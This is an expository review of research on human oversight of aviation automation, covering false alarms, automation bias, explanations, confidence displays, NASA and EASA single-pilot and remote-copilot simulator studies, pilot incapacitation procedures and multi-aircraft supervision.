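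Reliable Robotics (2025) announced a NASA contract in December 2025 for more flights with the Caravan, to collect data at and around airports and to test contingency procedures, the plans for when something goes wrong. The same flights could include a test of the remote pilot. It would need an encounter that the pilot does not expect, late in an otherwise uneventful shift, with the crew of the other aircraft ready to turn away.

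## Experiments on trust, false alarms and explanations

The pilots in NASA's warning experiment could safely believe every alert. Real threats are much rarer in service, so most alerts can be false even when the detector is good.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose onboard software makes 100,000 checks, and a real threat is present in 10 of them. The software detects 99 per cent of real threats and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the other checks. On average it gives 9.9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only 9 per cent of the alerts are real. In general, let *p* be the probability that a threat is present, *d* the probability that the software detects it, and *f* the probability of a false alarm when there is no threat. The share of alerts that are real is then

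*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Even a detector that never missed a threat would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. Reducing the false-alarm rate would help far more, because that rate applies to the 99,990 checks in which nothing is wrong.

The remote pilot sees individual alerts, not these rates. If 9 per cent of alerts are real, there is a 39 per cent chance that the first ten will all be false. A pilot with that experience has good reason to study the camera picture before acting, which delays the response, and may eventually stop looking. A pilot who ignored every alert would be right about ten times out of eleven, but would also ignore the one real hazard, such as a truck on the runway.

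Raising the score at which the software gives an alert reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more threats. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that the scores for threats and for harmless scenes follow bell curves of the same width. The first row is the example above.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 checks | Threats detected | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
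| 0.1% | 100 | 99% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 96% | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 88% | 90% |

In the last row, the alerts are believable, but the software misses one threat in eight. A pilot who has learned to believe the alerts has little reason to look for trucks when there is no alert.

A second sensor can improve on this. Suppose the software gives an alert only when a radar confirms the camera's finding, and the radar detects 99 per cent of threats with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The pair would detect 98 per cent of threats, and 91 per cent of the alerts would be real. These figures hold only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. A shadow may cause an error in the camera but not the radar, while heavy rain could affect both.

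### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

People reject correct advice, perhaps more often than they accept wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with 1,592 members of the public. Participants could change their answers after a computer made a recommendation. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9 per cent of trials. Both groups rejected correct recommendations significantly more often than they followed wrong ones.

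That result covers only one of the two errors in automation bias. The other is failing to notice a problem that the software has not reported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of both errors in aviation and in monitoring tasks, mostly with older, conventional automation. It also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels, some of which were wrong. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. A station that requires one click to accept a proposed action but four to refuse it would probably also lead pilots to correct fewer mistakes.

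Some of the best measurements of automation bias come from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on this bias in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which faulty decision aids made a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely.

Whether a study finds automation bias depends on who takes part and what task they do. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found it paid people online to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find it all used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. This is a reason to give more weight to experiments with pilots and not to assume that a figure from an online panel applies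 to pilots.

### Thirty-two pilots and a closed airport

In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 professional pilots, nearly all first officers, flew a simulated Airbus A320 and chose where to divert in three emergencies. A tablet showed each pilot a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather and distance.

The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight. The first group had only the table. For the second, software ranked the airports and recommended up to three. The third saw coloured hints about possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, but no recommendations. The fourth saw the hints in normal flight and recommendations once the emergency began. The rankings came from a hand-tuned formula rather than a trained model, but the formula used so many criteria that it was almost as hard to understand as a trained model.

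In the third emergency, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the other aircraft that would also divert there. Hanover filled up in the real event on which the scenario was based. The researchers had told the pilots that the software used only the information in the table.

| What the pilot saw | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
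|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The difference between the first two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.02, in a test that looked only for an increase), but its size is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly less risk with recommendations to 39 times as much. The other two groups did not differ significantly from the first.

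The hints may have influenced pilots too. The software marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, a good choice of airport. Many pilots considered the braking conditions acceptable but found the red hard to ignore. Cockpit rules reserve red for warnings, and this is a small example of the effect of using it for less serious conditions.

The recommendations were useful in another emergency, an engine failure. Pilots who had them decided about 85 seconds sooner than those with only the table, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose the airport that the software favoured. The researchers had designed that case so the software would be right. In the remaining case, a passenger's heart attack over the sea, almost everyone chose the same nearby airport with or without advice.

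Pilots who had hints first and recommendations later decided fastest in both urgent cases. In the medical emergency they decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots who had recommendations alone, though the evidence for this difference is weak (*p* = 0.07). Many had already picked an airport during the quiet part of the flight, so they only had to confirm it. A remote pilot station could likewise show landing options during the cruise, when the pilot has time to consider them.

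### Long watches and silent failures

A remote pilot on a night cargo flight may watch a screen for hours without an alert. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half-hour. NASA's warning experiment presented a threat every three minutes, so it could not test for this decline.

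In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when automation fails without an alert. Twenty-eight non-pilots sat in a simulated aircraft cabin and classified ships while an automated pilot flew. Some of the ships were armed, and the aircraft took damage if it came within their range. In one version, the automation followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to steer the aircraft around these danger zones. In the other, the automation avoided the zones itself.

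Automatic avoidance greatly reduced the damage when there were many ships. But sometimes the ships were too crowded for the software to calculate a safe path. It gave no warning, and the aircraft flew into a danger zone unless the participant rerouted it. Agbeyibor and colleagues report five unusually high damage scores from these failures and attribute them to over-reliance.

Eye trackers showed that participants looked at their control station just as much when the automation avoided the ships as when it did not. They apparently kept looking at the screen but focused on the ships they were classifying. A system that checks a remote pilot's attention by tracking gaze could therefore miss that the pilot has stopped monitoring the flight.

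Awareness also seemed to fall when the automation steered around the zones. In the busy scenarios, 70.3 per cent of participants answered a question about the situation correctly when they had to steer themselves, and 44.4 per cent when the automation did it. Part of the drop may have come from a harder question, since participants were asked about the number of red targets when they steered, and about which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships when the automation did.

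The software in this experiment could detect that its calculation had no solution, so the failure would have been easy to report. With an alert reading "no safe path found", participants would have known when to take over. The same approach would not work when a camera model misses a truck, because the model gives no sign that it has failed.

Recovery may also depend on what kind of software fails. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* describes teams that operated simulated remotely piloted aircraft through ten 40-minute missions. The researchers timed how long teams took to work out a new procedure after a failure and then to put it into practice. Teams recovered better from failures of automation than from failures of autonomy. A likely reason is that autonomy failures are harder to notice, because software that makes its own plans can keep producing plausible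 ones after it fails.

### Trust during flight tests

Most experiments measure trust once, with a questionnaire at the end. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, tried to measure it throughout a flight. The Canadian company Ribbit had fitted a two-seat Challenger 2 aeroplane with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. Between 2021 and 2023, Ribbit collected about 200 hours of test data, some with a safety pilot on board and some with a remote pilot.

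Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed the videos, flight displays and graphs. For each moment, they estimated on a scale from 0 to 1 how much they had trusted the automation and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. A person takes over when the trust needed exceeds their actual trust.

| Phase | Trust the crew needed | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | Sometimes took over because the automation drove too gently |
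| Takeoff | Rising with speed | The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch |
| Cruise | Steady | Trust grew slowly as the automation flew more precisely than the pilot |
| Landing | Highest | Required more of the automation than in any other phase |

The pilots in the taxi case thought the automation was safe but slow, which shows that taking over does not always mean distrust. On some flights the crew also had to rock the aircraft to measure its stability. The pilots accepted larger movements when they made them by hand, although they knew the automation had finer control.

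These curves are weak evidence about trust. The participants had no record of what they felt at the time and inferred it partly from how often they had disengaged the autopilot and how they had held their hands, so the curves are not independent evidence of why they took over. The five participants also rated flights they had conducted themselves, and most of the researchers work for Ribbit.

The crew also felt the acceleration and vibration of takeoff and the motion of the approach, and these sensations raised the trust they needed. A remote pilot feels none of this and may stay relaxed during a landing that would make a pilot on board reach for the controls.

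Trust can reasonably grow gradually during cruise, but uneventful flying is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. After 200 hours without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about one per 67 hours. A person could easily come to trust the automation much more than this evidence justifies.

### NASA's ground station for 30 aircraft

Brandt, Lachter and colleagues (2017), in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, tested a ground station designed to let people question the automation's advice. The six participants were four airline dispatchers with a median of 11 years' experience and two airline pilots with more than 10,000 flight hours each. They followed up to 30 simulated airliners over the western United States, each with a pilot on board, and helped when something went wrong. They could read any aircraft's flight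 instruments but could not control it.

The station gave an alert if, for example, an aircraft left its route, bad weather lay ahead, or the pilot on board failed to acknowledge a cockpit alert. Each alert was red, amber or green, depending on its priority. It also showed whether the operator had to act or someone else, such as the pilot on board, was responsible. With 30 aircraft on the screen, knowing who is responsible can keep an operator from working on a problem that someone else is already handling.

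When an aircraft had to divert, the operator selected one of 13 "plays", such as a medical emergency. Software called the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner then ranked the possible airports. The full version of the station added an electronic checklist that divided the tasks between the operator and the automation, and it showed how the airports compared on fuel, time, distance and services, and how much weight each factor carried. In one example, the software ranked Cheyenne first for a sick passenger because a trauma centre was 3 nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft but farther from a trauma centre. An operator who thought flight time mattered more could move a slider and get a new ranking.

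Each participant had about three and a half hours of training and then worked through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the full version and one with a plain version. The plain version ranked the airports but did not show the factors or the weights, and its checklist was on paper. The two accounts of the study disagree on whether the plain version gave reasons for the recommended airport. Brandt and colleagues write that a window with reasons appeared in both versions, but the slides in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, by Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, show the reasons only in the full one.

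All six preferred the full version. On a scale where 9 meant a complete preference for it, their average scores for awareness, workload, efficiency and similar qualities were between 8.33 and 8.67. They also rated the planner itself after each scenario, on another nine-point scale, and those ratings differed much less between versions. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the extra features had no effect.

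| Statement | Full version | Plain version | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am confident that the diversions I chose were appropriate | 7.83 | 6.33 | 0.01 |
| The recommended diversions were acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| I am confident that the recommended diversions were appropriate | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0.17 |
| I would rely on the planner in a hard task with little time | 8.00 | 7.33 | 0.24 |
| I would rely on its recommendation without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | 0.41 |

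Only the first difference, in participants' confidence in themselves, is statistically significant. With five comparisons, the chance of at least one reaching the usual 5 per cent level by luck is up to one in four. Six people are too few to detect any but a large effect, so the features may still have made a difference in the other rows.

Participants rated the spoken alerts 7.17 out of 9 for usefulness, but the station spoke over both the operator and the pilot. One participant said that the announcements of new routes became "somewhat mundane". Voice commands worked for only some people.

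Strybel and colleagues reported the participants' behavior, which is more informative than their preferences. They timed each change of flight plan and used cameras to record where the operator looked.

| For each flight-plan change | Full version | Plain version | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 101 s | 64 s | 0.026 |
| Looking at the planner | 54 s | 28 s | 0.009 |
| Looking at the traffic map | 38 s | 21 s | 0.10 |
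| Looking at other displays | 10 s | 16 s | 0.06 |

The participants reported a lower workload with the full version even though they took 37 seconds longer. Moving the sliders explains part of the extra time, but when participants left them alone, they still looked at the planner for 42 seconds. In the lavatory fire case, five of the six participants changed the weight given to distance. This suggests they disagreed with the preset value, which they could not have discovered or corrected on the plain version.

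The last row is somewhat concerning because participants seem to have looked less at the flight instruments and charts when shown the planner's reasons, and those sources could have exposed a mistake by the planner. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better diversions, but their results do not show whether it did. A pilot planning a diversion can take an extra 37 seconds, but a traffic warning allows only 25 seconds in total.

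In *Human Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues moved similar features to a tablet in a simulated cockpit and tested them with 12 airline pilots. The pilots reported that the features made diversion decisions easier and reduced their workload. These are again opinions about the tool, and they don't show whether the decisions improved.

### Explanations and correct decisions

An explanation can make people like a system, trust it, feel sure of themselves and agree with it more often without improving their decisions. Greater trust is desirable only if the software is trustworthy. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports an experiment outside aviation in which every format of explanation raised trust. Rule-based explanations, for example, raised the average trust score from 56.4 to 59.9.

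*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions as well as trust. The researchers trained a model to detect cyberattacks on drones from network traffic and flight data. They then chose 20 of its verdicts, 14 right and six wrong, and asked 57 people to judge them. A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third could open a dashboard with charts showing which measurements had influenced the model and what would have changed its verdict. The rest could ask a chatbot, which drew on the same analysis and answered in ordinary sentences. Participants answered before using the explanations and again afterwards.

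| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Changed a wrong answer when the model was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about ten percentage points, but much of the gain seems to come from participants agreeing more often with a model that was usually right. Participants with explanations scored barely above the 70 per cent they would have got by agreeing with the model every time.

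The third row matters most for oversight, because a human overseer is there to catch the cases the software gets wrong. People who had the chatbot gave up a correct answer in about nine out of ten of those cases. They rated it slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted it about equally (4.23 against 4.20), so neither rating revealed the problem. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent sentences made the evidence seem more certain than it was.

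The participants knew about AI but did not have to be drone operators, and they reviewed past incidents rather than overseeing a live flight. An experienced remote pilot might be better at resisting a wrong explanation, though perhaps not when hurried.

Evidence from other fields also favours explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) states its conclusion in its title, and cites a mushroom-picking experiment with a similar result. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, accept that explanations can reduce over-reliance under certain conditions, but doubt that those conditions often hold outside the laboratory. An explanation probably helps most when people can check the advice against something they can see for themselves. A remote pilot can check a box around a truck by looking at the picture inside it, but has nothing to compare with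 a chart showing that a network measurement contributed 0.3 to a score.

Pilots may also want a different kind of explanation from the one researchers usually provide. In the diversion experiment, three pilots asked why the software had made a recommendation, while 17 wanted to know what it took into account, such as whether the flight time included the approach. Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations made a mistake that a statement such as "traffic at Hanover not considered" would have addressed. They had heard a general version of this warning before the flight, so the warning probably has to appear next to the recommendation to have any effect. For a runway camera, the equivalent might be "far end of runway not visible".

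Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which users first had to make their own decision or wait for the recommendation. Both methods reduced over-reliance, but users disliked them. A pilot in Zhang and colleagues' own study compared the idea to a captain who keeps quiet about a preferred airport so that the first officer will give an honest opinion. Delaying the advice would suit a diversion with several minutes to spare, but a pilot who has 25 seconds to avoid another aircraft needs it immediately.

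### Showing the software's confidence

Confidence scores are simpler than explanations, and the evidence for them is better. Zhang and colleagues report that these scores have repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on a model, provided the scores match how often the model is right.

One of the clearest tests used a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, and the other half saw its current confidence as it changed during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. Pilots can use a changing score, unlike an overall figure, to judge which alerts to doubt.

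In another icing experiment, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had one that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the display that gave commands did the most harm. A pilot can check a description of the icing against how the aircraft is flying, which is harder to do with a command because it leaves out the observation behind it.

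A score that is accurate in testing can also mislead in service, for the same reason that most alerts are false. Suppose developers test a runway detector on images of which half contain a truck, and 99 per cent of the alerts with a score of 0.99 are correct. In that test, an image with a truck was 99 times as likely to get a score of 0.99 as an image without one. On real approaches, suppose only one image in 10,000 contains a truck. If the ratio stays the same in service, the odds that an alert with this score is correct are 99 × 1/9,999, or about 1 to 100, even though the screen would show 99 per cent.

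To avoid this, developers have to adjust the score for how rare trucks really are and then check it on images from ordinary flights. Unfamiliar conditions, such as smoke over the runway, can still produce a confident wrong answer. In their drone experiment, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included some verdicts that were wrong with high confidence and others that were right with low confidence, so anyone who relied on the score alone would have misjudged them.

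The remote pilot also needs time to use the score. If the camera finds the truck 60 seconds out, the pilot can respond to "low confidence" by enlarging the picture or calling the tower. At 20 seconds out, with 2.5 seconds to answer, the pilot has no time to do either, and the score only gives them more to read.

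## Simulator studies of crewing from the ground

The experiments so far assumed a fixed crew size. Two proposals would change it, one by moving an airliner's second pilot to the ground as a remote copilot and the other by assigning several aircraft to one supervisor. Either change would affect who notices an alert, whether anyone checks the response, and how long it takes before someone is free to deal with the alert.

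### One pilot in a cockpit built for two

NASA began to study single-pilot airliners in 2012. Johnson's 2015 summary, *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, describes the simplest test, in which airline pilots flew complete simulated flights both in pairs and alone, with today's automation and no help from the ground. Workload and errors rose when they flew alone, but the only errors were missed call signs, and the pilots called the workload manageable. They also said they could not have coped alone with bad weather, a complicated airport or any kind of failure, so an easy flight is a poor test of what the second pilot contributes.

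*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, describes a joint NASA and FAA experiment in which 36 pilots from five airlines flew a Boeing 737 training simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. The backup generator was already out of service when the shaft driving the left generator broke, about 15 minutes before the descent.

Six crews handled this as a pair. In six others, the captain was resting, unable to see or hear the cockpit, and returned two minutes after the alert. In the remaining six runs, one pilot flew alone throughout.

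| | Two pilots | One pilot, one resting | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right checklist first | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Ran the right checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Average time to start a checklist | About 100 s | 241 s | About 100 s |

The lone pilots started a checklist as quickly as the pairs, but more often picked the wrong one. One lone pilot was so busy flying, talking to the controller and dealing with the electrical faults that he ran no checklist. The right checklist has the pilot disconnect the broken drive, which prevents further damage and possibly an engine fire. The aircraft also switched off equipment automatically to save power. This could stop the air conditioning units, with no explanation to the pilots, and cause the cabin to lose pressure. None of the three lone pilots whose cabins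 lost pressure put on an oxygen mask.

Six runs in each group are too few to support a firm conclusion. If a second pilot made no difference, a gap of three against one or larger would still occur by chance in about a quarter of such experiments. Even among the pairs, half began with the wrong checklist, probably because the failure lit several alerts at once, each with its own checklist. A collector message of the kind the FAA allows might have helped every group by pointing to the one procedure that mattered.

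### Two pilots in separate rooms

A remote copilot could restore the second opinion, but only by voice and screen. In another of the NASA studies that Johnson summarises, crews flew difficult diversions side by side and then in separate rooms with an open microphone between them. The researchers found no evidence that separation made the flying worse, but they found many more moments when one pilot was confused about what the other was doing. In a cockpit, a pilot can see a colleague reach for the altitude knob without being told.

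NASA then built tools to replace these glances. Each pilot had a touch panel that showed who was responsible for speed, heading, altitude, the flight computer and the radio. The pilots could also see each other on video and mark up shared charts. In the next study, which used even harder flights, one pilot worked from the ground as first officer. Crews with the tools exchanged more information and acknowledged each other more often than crews without them. All the flights ended successfully. The pilots still preferred to sit together but agreed that the arrangement looked feasible.

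A remote copilot who helps only when something goes wrong also has to catch up with the flight. In *Pilot situation awareness and its implications for single pilot operations*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues (2015) studied 35 commercial pilots to test how much this matters. In some runs, the participant monitored ten aircraft as a dispatcher until one captain asked for help, then became that captain's first officer. In others, the participant joined as a specialist who had not been monitoring the aircraft. Every flight had to divert, for example because of a sick passenger or a failed hydraulic pump.

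Watching the aircraft beforehand brought no measurable benefit. Specialists and dispatchers answered questions about the flight equally well, and their ratings of safety and of their own usefulness did not differ significantly. The specialists answered faster than dispatchers who had watched the aircraft but not yet spoken to its captain (5.0 seconds versus 6.7). Brandt and colleagues suggest that a good display lets a newcomer catch up quickly, and that much of what a dispatcher knows is no longer useful once an engine has failed and the old destination no longer matters.

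This is encouraging for diversions, which leave several minutes to think, but it provides little evidence about traffic warnings. In every run, a healthy captain noticed the problem, called for help and could explain it. The design also assumed a fast, high-capacity link, so the helper had the aircraft's data and a video of the cockpit at once.

### The European study

Aircraft manufacturers proposed two types of operation to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), one pilot flies the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), only one pilot is on board. EASA commissioned research, and the final reports appeared in June 2025. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) conclude in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that researchers cannot currently show that cruising with one pilot at the controls is as safe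 as cruising with two. A separate report, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), covers single-pilot operations. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it goes further.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Crews dealt with a passenger whose illness slowly got worse and with a double hydraulic failure. One pilot left the cockpit to rest, and the other had to decide when to call for help. The resting pilot came back about two minutes after the call but had to wait another 15 minutes before taking part in any decision, to allow for the grogginess that follows sleep.

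Most crews found this wait hard to keep to. Several pilots thought it unrealistic, especially for a captain returning to an emergency. Pilots who called for help early in the medical case had a lower workload than those who called late. One pilot working alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew caught the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. The resting pilots spent their breaks in a briefing room or coffee bar and did not sleep, so the experiment could not measure grogginess.

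A second experiment, in an A320 simulator, looked at fatigue and boredom. Four-fifths of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews handled an engine fire equally well with and without a preceding rest period, but the pilot who had rested was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

The conclusion means that equal safety has not been proven. The researchers did not measure a higher accident rate, and they had too few crews to detect one. Manufacturers had also withheld details of their planned systems, so Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well these would support a lone pilot.

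The experiments also did not include a remote copilot. A remote copilot might ease several of the problems they exposed, as the table sets out, but this is still an inference.

| Problem with one pilot at the controls | What a remote copilot might change |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks the pilot's decisions | Could check them, if the station shows the same data |
| A woken pilot may think poorly for up to 35 minutes | Would already be awake, but might not know the flight |
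| After a sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to put on a mask | Would be unaffected |
| The pilot may need the toilet before the rest period ends | Could watch the automation in the meantime |
| Equipment detects incapacitation less reliably than a colleague | Could talk to the pilot and watch by video |

### When the pilot stops responding

Incapacitation is the hardest of these problems because the person who would normally call for help cannot. In a shared cockpit, the other pilot may notice closing eyes, sweating or an illogical command, and can ask about it. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, averaging 90 seconds. They treat this as the standard any replacement has to meet, and found no single instrument that detects every form of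 impairment.

A camera can measure blinking and how far the eyelids close, but it may fail when the pilot wears sunglasses or the light changes. Heart or brain sensors would provide more information, but pilots are unlikely to accept wearing them. Software can check for unusual commands, but a healthy pilot may give no commands for long stretches of the cruise. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a sudden collapse would then go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights often carry no cabin crew.

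Another option comes from railways, where drivers have to respond regularly to show that they are alert. The cockpit could prompt the pilot to press a button every *T* seconds and allow 30 seconds for a response. A pilot who collapses at a random moment would miss the next prompt, on average *T*/2 seconds later, and the alert would follow 30 seconds after that. To match the 90-second average, *T* has to be 120 seconds, which means 75 prompts in a 150-minute rest period. If a healthy pilot misses one prompt in a thousand, about 7 per cent of rest periods would produce a false alarm. Some of these misses would come from drowsiness, which staff on the ground would want to know about anyway.

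A European project called SAFELAND worked out what should happen after the alert. Martins, Lieb and colleagues, in *Evaluation of operating procedures for single pilot incapacitation*, describe the steps for an aircraft in cruise:

1. An onboard system detects that the pilot is incapacitated and alerts a ground operator who is supporting several aircraft.
2. The operator calls the pilot to confirm it, takes control and becomes pilot in command.
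3. The operator checks the aircraft's condition, declares an emergency and tells air traffic control that the ground now has control.
4. A stand-by operator, who has been studying the flight plan and the aircraft's systems, receives a short briefing, then requests and accepts control.
5. The stand-by operator chooses an airport with the airline's operations centre, sends a new flight plan to the aircraft and lands it.

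If the pilot collapses during the approach, the procedure skips the handover, because an approach operator is already supporting that aircraft alone.

Five Swiss airline pilots and five Swedish air traffic controllers tried this in a simulator. The controllers found it differed little from the emergencies they already handle. The pilots also rated the procedures well, but three of them disliked handling the emergency alone and suggested adding a second person on the ground. Four pilots felt they were not fully in control, because they could only set a heading, altitude or speed. The designers had ruled out steering by hand because a signal's round trip by geostationary satellite takes about 1.7 seconds.

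The trial supports the division of tasks, but Martins and colleagues assumed a detector that works, a link that never fails and an aircraft that can land itself. They simulated only a complete collapse, in good weather. A pilot in the early stages of a stroke might answer the call and insist that everything is fine. Someone on the ground would then have to risk either leaving a sick pilot in command or overruling a healthy one. When and whether to take command was perhaps the most controversial question at NASA's 2012 workshop. Some participants thought it ruled out single-pilot airliners, and others thought it overblown. In the copilot replacement application, the pilot on board can even disconnect the ground.

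The link might also fail after the pilot has collapsed, so NASA's concept requires the automation to be able to land the aircraft by itself. Such an aircraft would not need the remote copilot to land safely. The copilot would contribute judgement, such as choosing the longer runway or the airport near a hospital, and would explain the plan to air traffic control.

### The industry's case and the unions' case

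Manufacturers argue that today's automation already lets one pilot manage long stretches of cruise, and that new systems and procedures can make up for the missing second pilot. There is some precedent for this. A 1950s airliner had a cockpit crew of five, including a navigator and a radio operator, and equipment has since replaced three of them. According to *Single-pilot airline operations*, most major manufacturers and avionics suppliers are now working on single-pilot aircraft. The ATI, a British industry institute, expects in *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021) that single-pilot cockpits will drive the development of technology that would be useful for any size of crew.

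Smaller cockpit crews are also attractive because they could save money. Johnson estimates that removing the first officer would cut the cost of the cockpit crew by about half, before paying for new equipment and ground staff. Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, in *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, also expect savings if airlines introduce the change properly. Brandt and colleagues cite a shortage of pilots in the United States as another reason. The economic case for the more modest European idea looks weaker. Rutten and colleagues expect it to require extra spending on equipment and training, and to save money only if regulators relax the limits on pilots' working hours. They found no sign that regulators would do so.

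The pilots' unions reply that a second pilot does much more than share the workload. *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), from the US pilots' union ALPA, calls two pilots on the flight deck the key to safety and security. In another paper, ALPA warns that the incapacitation of a lone pilot could be catastrophic, that hackers could attack a remote link, that encryption would add delay, and that the savings are doubtful. After the European study, the international pilots' federation IFALPA said that "safety cannot be compromised for commercial convenience", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. IFALPA also acknowledged that the study was not a final verdict.

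Accident statistics don't settle the dispute. Kramer and colleagues note that investigators name the flight crew as a cause in more than 60 per cent of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. Almost nobody counts the accidents that crews prevent, so the statistics cannot show how many more accidents would happen without a second pilot.

Opponents of remote crewing also appeal to "shared fate". A pilot on board risks dying in a crash along with the passengers, and so has a stronger reason than a pilot on the ground to stay alert, question a doubtful instruction and refuse to fly in dangerous weather. Passengers may reasonably want the person responsible for them to share their risk.

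Simulators cannot test the argument that pilots fly more safely because they share their passengers' danger, since nobody in a simulator is in danger. Fear seems to have limits as a safeguard, because many European pilots said in a survey for the EASA project that they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. Like remote pilots, air traffic controllers are responsible for people's lives without sharing their danger, and they are licensed, trained and supervised. Sharing the danger probably matters most when a pilot decides whether to accept a risk, such as whether to take off, and less in the seconds after an alert, when skill and good information matter more. A pilot on board who works with a remote copilot still shares the passengers' danger, but this safeguard is lost if nobody on board can fly the aircraft.

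If every single-pilot airliner had its own full-time copilot on the ground, the airline would still pay two pilots per flight. Brandt and colleagues therefore consider ground copilots cost-effective only if each one handles more than one aircraft, which would combine the two crewing proposals.

### From four aircraft to ten

NASA's Langley Research Center studies this work with a ground station called MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans), which controls small drones that stand in for future air taxis. A widely quoted finding from the project concerns the increase from four aircraft to ten. According to an undated article in Aerospace America, the researchers reported it in a paper at the SciTech Forum in Orlando. The forum met near Washington in 2023 and moved to Orlando in January 2024, so the paper dates from 2024 at the earliest.

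The team flew five drones at once for that work, each with its own supervisor. The researchers then simulated the supervision of several aircraft and asked for comments. Operators who saw static mock-ups of a screen with ten aircraft worried that it showed too much and that they would pay much less attention to the rest of the station. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface.

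The static mock-up had no moving aircraft and no alerts to miss, so the finding rests on what operators expected to happen. The study did not test a limit of four aircraft, and a supervisor might fail with three or manage six. A consultant who heard the presentation went further, telling the magazine that more than four would be problematic and welcoming this as the first practical ratio. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said that the number depends on what the operator has to do.

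The project's earlier work found problems even when operators flew only one aircraft at a time. In *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023), six operators flew simulated drones and seven flew real ones. They complained of repeated nuisance alerts. According to one comment, an operator did not notice a lost link until after the flight. Another operator noticed one and was told that this was normal.

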